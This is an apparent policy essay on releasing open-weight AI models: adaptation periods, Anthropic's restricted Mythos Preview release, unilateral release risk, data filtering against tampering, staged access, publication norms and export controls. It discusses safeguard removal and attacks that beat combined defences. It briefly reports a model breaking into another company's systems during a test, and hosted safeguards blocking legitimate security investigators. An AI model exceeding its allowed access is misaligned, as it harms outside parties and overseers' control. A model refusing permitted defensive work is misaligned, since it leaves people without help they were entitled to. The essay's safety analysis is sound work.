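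Toner still sees value in delay. She calls the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what wrongdoers will soon be able to do and can build defences. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and testers by spotting dangerous capabilities earlier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability does 10 units of harm for each month that wrongdoers have it before the defence is ready. Work on the defence starts when the capability first appears at the frontier. The table shows the total harm.

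| Time needed to build the defence | Weights public at once | Public after 4 months | Public after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| 36 months | 360 | 320 | 290 |

A four-month delay prevents 40 units of harm whether the defence takes nine months or 36, so delay is just as valuable when the defence is slow. But a slow defence leaves far more harm unprevented, which matters a great deal if a catastrophe could happen in any unprotected month. If nobody starts work on the defence until wrongdoers have the capability, the delay only postpones the harm.

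Software belongs near the top of the table, at least when a well-staffed company can fix its own product and send the fix to users automatically. Fixes take longer at power stations and hospitals. Toner suggests using the time to train the people who run such systems, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large attack.

Biological defences vary more in how long they would take. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, which could plausibly happen within months if somebody pays for it, but a universal flu vaccine would take longer. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that defence against an engineered pandemic virus would take several years even in the best case, and he points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines.

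Toner thought the adaptation period had already begun for one biological danger, models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. It is unclear from the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models whether they could give such help. If they could, a lag of less than a year means most of this adaptation period has already passed.

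She also admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. Still, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones. Defences that reduce the damage work regardless of who has the model.

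### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic set out to create an adaptation period. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release, so it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

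Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated "high" or "critical". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in one version. According to Anthropic, an older Claude model had found 22 for a version released earlier in the year. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the newer model and much better techniques for directing models and filtering out false alarms.

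Repairs went much more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Maintainers had repaired 75 (14 per cent) of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827.

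Anthropic expected the number of fixes to rise, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and some fix flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that fixing flaws was a bottleneck, as a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports.

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. The first complaint is fair for open-source projects but not for Firefox. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and Iozzo's comparison of open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus gives this some support. However, AISI, which has no product to sell, found a large jump in the ability to carry out attacks, which is a different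 skill from finding flaws.

Partial repairs protect less than their number suggests, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is over 99 per cent. Repairing 14 of them lowers it only to about 99 per cent, and even repairing 90 leaves it at 40 per cent. The last few repairs do most of the good. (Real systems have other defences, so one flaw often isn't enough.)

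Repairs can also help attackers for a while. Once a developer publishes corrected code, anyone can compare it with the old version and find the flaw before users have installed the update. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done the same with unshipped repairs for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. So at least part of the skill that Anthropic restricted in April was publicly available about six months later. Anthropic's existing public models already had some of it when run without safeguards.

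That timing fits Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The restricted release led to repairs that would otherwise have come later, though nobody outside knows how many attacks they prevented. The release also reached about 200 organisations, whereas Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools. Everyone else mostly spent the adaptation period waiting for someone upstream to send repairs.

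### One optimist is enough

Anthropic could restrict only its own model. An adaptation period ends when any capable developer publishes an equivalent model, so its length depends on the least cautious capable developer.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details then spread. None of the scientists wants to do harm. Each estimates the value of publishing with some error, and the scientist with the most favourable estimate acts on it, even though that estimate is likely to be too favourable.

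If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to release a dangerous model, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 40 per cent. With twenty equally careful developers, it is 64 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse applies to any action that one party can take alone, but it does the most damage when the action is irreversible. Others may persuade the most optimistic developer to stop offering a dangerous model as a hosted service, but no one can recall the weights once the developer has published them, so everyone is exposed to the consequences of its mistake.

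Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by acting only if most of the others agree. If the ten developers in the example released a model only when at least six of them favoured release, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 40 per cent to about 1 in 360,000.

This improvement depends on the developers making independent mistakes. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they will all be right or all be wrong, and deferring to the vote leaves the chance of a mistaken release at 5 per cent. Real developers fall somewhere between these extremes, since they use many of the same tests and read the same papers.

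Deferring to the group can also go wrong for other reasons. Its members may share an interest in the outcome, as companies that sell access to hosted models do when they judge whether a free competitor is too dangerous to release. One member may know something the others don't, in which case it should tell them before anyone votes, if it safely can. And some developers may never have agreed to defer. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an agreement among American companies would not bind. Those who defer would then gain only the usual few months of delay.

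A rule that lets any one party block a release has the opposite fault. If ten reviewers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a useful model, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. But a mistaken block is less permanent than a mistaken release, because reviewers can lift a block when they learn more but can't recall released weights. This is a reason to accept more mistaken delays than mistaken releases, up to a limit, because keeping a useful model private may allow accidents and attacks that it would have prevented.

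### The case for openness

The industry letter in favour of open-weight models, published on 24 July 2026, asked American policymakers not to restrict them prematurely. The number of signatories kept growing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 on the first day, CBS News reported more than 70, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter's text, gives more than 270 as of 3 August.

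The signatories argue against a prohibition, which does not commit them to releasing any particular model or to the view that publishing a dangerous one is safe. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI both signed, although they offer mostly closed models. The signatories also accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

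One argument for release is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The best example is from July, when Hugging Face staff investigated an attack on the company's systems. They first tried leading hosted models, but they had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left their systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises others to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

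Hugging Face's experience is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but weaker evidence that they need the newest one in downloadable form, because GLM-5.2 worked despite being months behind the frontier. A host could also have solved part of the problem by verifying its customers. Anthropic, for example, already lifts certain restrictions for verified security professionals. But verification takes time that a company under attack may not have, and it wouldn't have kept the evidence on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

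Outside researchers also need a model's weights for some safety research, including some of the work of AISI's team that studies how models work internally. Having the weights also lets researchers repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They don't always need the most capable model, but findings about an old, weak model may not hold for the models that cause the most concern.

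The argument about power is the hardest to weigh against a number of prevented attacks. If a few companies control the only capable models, they can decide what everyone else may use AI for, raise prices, or withdraw a service that a whole industry depends on. A government can also cut off everyone's access by ordering those companies to do so, as with Claude Fable 5. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post whose author is neutral about open weights, suggests that open weights could decide whether people live as independent farmers or as serfs of a corporation.

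Open weights only partly spread this power. Large models need expensive chips, so whoever owns the data centres keeps some control. The leading companies also stay several months ahead, and downloading a model doesn't give people the ability to train a better one. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether those models have open weights, since a state could train the most dangerous one in secret. But a developer that publishes the world's most capable model also gives it to those governments.

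The programmer who writes as antirez goes further and considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff test a new model. The July incident, which began in OpenAI's own tests, fits this prediction. But his argument is about accidents with the newest models, so it provides little evidence about deliberate misuse of slightly older ones.

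### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting to ban its free competitors. Writing for Anthropic, Amodei answered that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the signatories that such models widen access and give customers more control. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be terrorists.

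The signatories think broad access helps defenders, but Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, above all in biology. He wants to settle the question by requiring tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says the tests would have to be global and include China to work, which he thinks may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

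*Open Questions On Open Weights* calls this reply ambiguous. It notes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei praises only those without dangerous capabilities. The criticism has some force, because requiring a test before release amounts to banning any model that fails, and Amodei doesn't say how many future open-weight models he expects to pass. But this is still different from a ban on all open-weight models, because the result would depend on evidence about each model.

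The blog post also argues for waiting to campaign for restrictions. Its author expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a small attack in that early period to frighten governments into acting. He thinks campaigning now would use up political influence that safety advocates need for the danger of an AI takeover, which may come without early warning. He acknowledges the serious counterargument that attacks are so rare, and AI advances so fast, that nobody may attempt one while it would still do little harm.

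Waiting for a warning is also risky because releases are irreversible. A government that reacts to the first attack can stop the next release, but it cannot recall the models people have already downloaded. This matters little if the model used in the attack can help kill only two people, but several stronger models may have come out by the time anyone traces the attack, and a ban would be too late for all of them. Waiting therefore works best when capability rises slowly compared with the time governments take to notice and act.

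### Who gains more from publication?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research does more to prevent misuse than to enable it. They started from computer security, where researchers have a strong tradition of disclosing flaws, and warned against applying that tradition to AI without checking whether the same conditions hold.

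Publication helps an attacker little if they would have found the same knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders a lot if many more people start looking for a solution, an effective solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. Disclosure works well in software because all three conditions for defence often hold. The table applies them to three cases.

| Question | A popular browser | Hospital equipment | A pandemic virus |
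|---|---|---|---|
| Does publicity bring in people who can help? | Yes, including paid staff and outside researchers | Some, but few know the equipment | Yes, but they need laboratories and trials |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a repair to the code | Often, unless the maker has stopped supporting it | Perhaps a vaccine or drug, after a long search |
| How soon does it reach everyone? | Days or weeks | Months or years | Years, in Amodei's estimate |

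Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both him and a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can. Both can be right, because Delangue's claim fits the first column, where one repair protects everybody, and Papadatos's example comes from the second.

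The Firefox results make even the first column less reassuring. If a public model can turn a repair into an attack before users get the update, even a short delay in reaching them matters more than it used to. The same model can help Mozilla write and test the repair, so openness speeds up both attackers and defenders. Defenders gain less, though, because they still have to wait for hundreds of millions of people to install the update.

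Shevlane and Dafoe's questions also give different answers for a finding and for a model. A paper that describes a single flaw shows defenders exactly what to repair, but defenders who receive the weights of a model that can find thousands of flaws still have to find and repair them. The order of access matters a lot here, because defenders who have the model first can make many of the repairs before attackers start looking. This favours early access for defenders followed by wider release, at least where repairs are quick. Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to repair one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the delay can't have allowed for many repairs.

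### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Two broader strategies follow from these disagreements. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favour nonproliferation, which means keeping models that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other wrongdoers. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into the models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should instead become resilient by building defences that limit harm no matter who has the technology. They think nonproliferation would make things worse in the long run, because everyone would depend on a few models and be exposed to the same flaws.

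Both sides accept that people may misuse AI to do serious harm. Their disagreement is largely about three facts.

The first question is whether anything about AI stays scarce enough to control. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was somewhat enforceable only because bombs require enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training the newest models, but not for running last year's models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year. On this point the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, unless the aim is only to delay.

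They also disagree about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, which would leave time to adapt. But attackers don't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise, and in the spring of 2026 cyber capabilities advanced far enough to overload the people who repair software. Slow adoption can help attackers because it slows the spread of defences.

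The last disagreement is about whether resilience is achievable against the worst threats. It is partly achievable in software, as the Firefox example shows. Nobody has shown that it is achievable against an engineered virus, so the case for withholding some capabilities as long as possible is much stronger there. Withholding would still eventually have to give way to another approach, because the cost of reproducing those capabilities would keep falling.

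Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when she questions them, want only a delay of a year or two before open releases of new capabilities, and time for defenders to prepare. She supports that too. She would use export controls on chips to limit who can train the most advanced models, but thinks they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, she says, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that an adaptation period would be enough if the danger came from the AI system itself.

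## What keeps a release reversible, or limits the harm when it is not?

A developer has the most influence over a release before it happens, when it can still decide what the model learns, who uses it first, and whether anyone else gets a copy. After it publishes the weights, limiting the harm is mostly up to others, such as web hosts, police and engineers who fix software.

### Testing the altered model

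People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so a developer planning an open release has to test how dangerous a modified version could be, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. UK AISI considers this kind of worst-case test crucial. It also recommends giving auditors full access, because an auditor who can only send messages to a model can't measure what someone could do by changing its weights.

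Even a good test may underestimate the danger. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for open-weight models, points out that testers' attacks show only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, since someone else may find a better attack.

An open release needs a wider safety margin than a hosted one. In an invented example, a developer accepts scores of up to 60 on a test of dangerous ability, and better tools add 10 points to a model's score in the two years after release. A model that scores 55 today is acceptable as a hosted service, because the developer can test it again and restrict it as its score approaches 60. If the weights are public, the model will pass 60 and nobody can restrict it, so the limit for an open release should be 50.

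These tests need specialists, who have to build the model they are worried about and then keep it from leaking. Governments could do some of the work for developers that can't afford it, but their capacity varies. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the American testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research.

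### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Researchers on UK AISI's safeguards team rated the available protections for open-weight models and called the ratings their best guesses. They gave some of their highest ratings to full-access audits, which measure the risk, and careful selection of training data, which reduces it. They gave much lower ratings to existing methods for training a finished model to resist tampering, because people can undo that training in minutes.

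Ordinary safety training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model, whereas data filtering keeps it out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design but differed in whether, and how strictly, their training text was filtered.

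The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms taken from about 24,000 biology papers on sensitive subjects. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small AI classifier then identified which of the rest to remove, using less than 1 per cent of the computing power that went into training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

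The team tested the models with harmless questions, because knowing the answers tends to correlate with having dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

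The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

| Challenge | Filtered model | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the sensitive subject | Far worse than an unfiltered model, and no better than chance in the second version of the test | Similar overall |
| Further training on unrelated text | Stays ignorant | Soon stops working |
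| Long further training on the sensitive subject | Largely resists 10,000 steps of training | Gives way much sooner |
| Relevant text supplied with the question | Answers well | Resists |
| Further training and supplied text together | Fails | Fails |

The filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. Resistance to retraining on unrelated text also matters for honest users, who can accidentally weaken other safeguards when they retrain a model.

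But 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the harmless set of papers and questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000. Nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need.

The last row of the table shows that combined safeguards can fail together. In the study, a single combined attack defeated every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking used together. If two safeguards were independent and each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, only 1 per cent would get past both. The team adds that a person who can find dangerous text to supply to a model could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is fair for facts, but a model might still help a beginner understand and apply them.

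The study also used only small, text-only models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and it covered only one subject in biology. Other researchers have found that filtering does not reliably stop a model from producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies. Skill at attacking computer systems could also be hard to filter out, because it draws on ordinary programming knowledge that developers want a model to have.

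Filtering can still change the decision about a release. In the earlier example of an open release with a net harm of 2, a filter that removed half of the 10 units of misuse would produce a net reduction in harm of 3, and one that removed a fifth would break even. The benefit disappears if an equally capable unfiltered model is already public. A developer has to choose the filter before training, and can't correct the released copies if the filter missed a subject. Filtering also makes the model less useful to scientists who study dangerous diseases for good reasons.

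### Widening access in stages

A developer that isn't sure a model is safe can host it for a few users first and admit more as it learns how they use the model. It can also give verified users functions that it withholds from the public. Both measures remain reversible as long as nobody outside the developer receives the weights.

OpenAI restricted access to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the highest level in its own framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI began offering more widely two days later refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to loosen the restrictions for more users through a programme called Daybreak. The case shows that a company can sell a model while holding back its most dangerous functions, but it does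 not yet show how many attacks this prevents.

Data filtering could make such arrangements more robust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could train a model without dangerous knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a library that contains that knowledge. This would work because a filtered model can still use whatever text people supply, which is otherwise its main weakness. Someone who got past the model's refusals would get little dangerous knowledge from the model itself, and the host could close the library at any time.

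Verification also excludes honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them intend serious harm. If the check stops nine of the ten but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the honest applicants, it refuses about 500 honest people, or more than 50 for each wrongdoer it stops. A host can correct these mistakes on appeal, whereas it could not undo a mistaken release of weights. But the refusals will fall more heavily on honest people who have trouble proving who they are or why they need a function. A bank can prove both easily, but a volunteer who maintains important software in her spare time may have no employer to vouch for her.

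The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes a related objection, that rules against open models would favour one way of building AI over another and give governments more power to interfere with people's access to information. The point about favouritism is hard to dispute, since companies that sell hosted models gain when hosting is the only permitted form of release. This is a good reason for someone other than those companies to set the conditions for access, and for restrictions to expire unless new evidence supports them.

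The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to limit the commercial advantage. The leading laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations. Smaller companies could plan around the schedule, and evaluators would have time to test each model before its irreversible release. But a fixed date could put pressure on evaluators to pass a model that isn't ready.

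Verifying customers does little to prevent accidents. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, mentions British government tests in which agents running on leading hosted models followed instructions in ways nobody intended. Trustworthy customers with an unrestricted model can have such accidents too, so hosts still need to monitor verified customers.

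### Publishing safety research

Nobody can withdraw a published finding, so researchers have to limit the risk beforehand. They can share a sensitive result first with the people who can act on it, publish the protective part without the harmful detail, or delay publication.

*Deep Ignorance* is an example of partial publication. The team released its models and filtering code, which let others check and use the protective result, but withheld its dataset of filtered text. The biology papers behind the filter came from another group, which shares them only with researchers who register. The registration requirement did not prevent the study, though it may have discouraged others from applying.

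Delayed publication comes from computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the maker has had time to repair it. This works well for a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards. With an open-weight model, waiting 90 days gives the developer time to improve its next model but leaves existing copies vulnerable, so a researcher might have to withhold the working method until the affected models are too outdated to be dangerous.

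Most safety research needs none of these precautions. The table suggests how a rule limited to catastrophic misuse could apply.

| Kind of research | What to publish | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, anomaly detection and AI control | Everything | Nothing in most cases |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | The design in outline and the overall results | Questions and answers that would teach the skill |
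| Data filtering | The design of the filter and how well it works | The dangerous text |
| Ways around a hosted model's safeguards | The full finding, after the host has repaired the flaw | The working method until then |
| Ways around an open-weight model's safeguards | The existence and seriousness of the weakness | The working method while dangerous models remain affected |
| General methods of making models follow instructions | Usually everything | Details that give wrongdoers a large new advantage |

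The last row is lenient because its methods prevent accidents only if many developers adopt them, even though they are also the methods that most clearly serve a bad principal. Withholding the details would also hinder small laboratories more than dictators, since a well-funded government could probably reproduce a general method from a short description.

Data filtering illustrates the drawback of secrecy that Guest and colleagues warned about. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have said they filter their training data, but that none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Outsiders had to train their own models to find out whether filtering worked. A peer reviewer who can't see the method or the data has the same difficulty and might approve a safeguard that doesn't work.

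Publication also lets others discover the limits of a promising idea. Anthropic reported some success with teaching a model false information about a subject. When O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a larger scale with false documents about biology, it didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions. A developer that knew only about the first experiment might have relied on a safeguard that can raise those scores.

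Smaller groups suffer most if "a limited group" means the staff of a few large companies. A journal or public institute could reduce this harm by appointing reviewers, including some from universities and smaller countries, to see the full work in confidence. It could also set a date for someone other than the authors to decide whether the secrecy is still justified. This would take time and money, so it makes sense only for the few findings that could contribute to a catastrophe.

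### Limiting the harm after release

If a developer discovers that its published model is dangerous, it can stop offering downloads and ask other sites to do the same. UK AISI says this can slow the model's spread, and that publishing a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. The replacement mainly limits accidents, since malicious users have little reason to switch.

MacCarthy thinks a government could go further and ban models that fail a safety assessment. People who wanted to use such a model would normally have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He answers the objection that only honest people would obey by pointing out that governments also outlaw guns and child pornography, even though some criminals evade those laws.

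The comparison is persuasive for common kinds of misuse. If a ban deterred 95 per cent of the people who would use a model to make sexual images of their acquaintances, it would prevent much harm. The comparison is weaker for catastrophes, because the few groups planning a mass killing would be among the people most willing to search for a stored copy. MacCarthy accepts that users and servers outside American jurisdiction are a problem, and hopes that cooperation with China would solve it. The United States and China already work together against child pornography networks and online scams.

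Restricting access to computing power can limit the harm from a released model even if some copies are never found. A cloud company that knows its customers can refuse to run a banned model or close a suspicious account, though this doesn't stop people who own enough hardware to run the model themselves. It also requires cloud companies to monitor their customers more closely, which honest businesses may resent.

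Criminal law applies to what people do with a model, so it still applies when the model can't be withdrawn. The American Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But police have to identify offenders before they can be punished, and when someone runs a private copy of a model, no host has records of its use. UK AISI suggests that hidden marks in a model's weights could help to trace it, though a careful criminal might remove them. The threat of prison is also unlikely to deter someone who expects to die in an attack.

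Stronger defences, such as stocks of protective equipment and faster software repairs, work no matter who has the model. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what customers are ordering and why. But hospitals, governments and volunteers pay for much of this work, while the developer that published the model may pay nothing. A levy on releases that add a large risk would correct part of that imbalance.

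### What export controls can do

The first American export rule on model weights, issued in January 2025, did not stop companies from releasing weights irreversibly. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but not those whose weights were already published. A company could therefore need a licence to send private weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them to the whole world. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire says the Trump administration is not enforcing these controls.

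The Commerce Department used export law in a new way in June 2026, when it treated access to a hosted model as an export and ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. In both episodes, the controls applied to models that their developer could have withdrawn anyway.

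Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at certain points. Two of these points, according to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, are the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. Khawam sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights themselves, and expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

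Export controls on chips may delay a model's release or limit how many copies people can run, but they can't be relied on to prevent the release. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites evidence that American controls have restricted the computing power of Chinese companies. But DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

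Requiring a licence for every foreign download would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wants the weights. Just Security objects that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. This is a strong objection to a rule for all open models. But if the rule covered only the few models that fail a test for catastrophic misuse, it would be meant to end open access to them, and banning their publication would be simpler than licensing each download.

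Controls also make customers wary of hosted models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at a summit in June that America's ability to switch off a model overnight would hurt both the countries that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. It also reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Price explains much of their popularity, and nobody has shown that the suspension of Fable 5 caused customers to switch. But if a government withdraws models too readily, it may push people towards ones that nobody can recall.

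China may restrict its own open releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the criteria for models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The proposal would restrict transfers of the technology but not access to certain AI services over the internet, which is roughly the opposite of the American rule of 2025.

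The public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies already have to register some transfers, including licensing the technology abroad, but that exporting an AI model is harder to define than exporting a metal ingot. If the final rules cover publishing weights, they could lengthen the adaptation period considerably, since several of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

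### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish a model's weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models have to test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are the same for open and hosted models, but a developer can't meet them in the same way once the weights are public. For example, the Act allows the European Commission to ask for a model's withdrawal or recall, but this would only stop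 official downloads, and existing copies would stay in use. For an open-weight model, the duty to reduce risks therefore matters most before release.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. The White House finalised a voluntary review of advanced models in August 2026. Three unnamed people said it would exclude open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by American companies. It is hard to tell which account is right because the government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

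MacCarthy argues that the reported exclusion of open models from government review makes no sense. During a test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems and altered them. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, which under the exclusion would escape review because anyone could download it. Some people object that reviewing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, but a better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed. The result remains relevant after release, and the government learns it while the developer can still keep the weights private.

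American policy had not moved towards such a requirement by early December. On 24 November a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, though the government was also considering tougher action against Chinese models. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a voluntary safety accord. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the White House announced do not mention publishing weights.

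A compulsory American review could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. Courts are generally suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a narrow rule with published criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a general power to refuse release.
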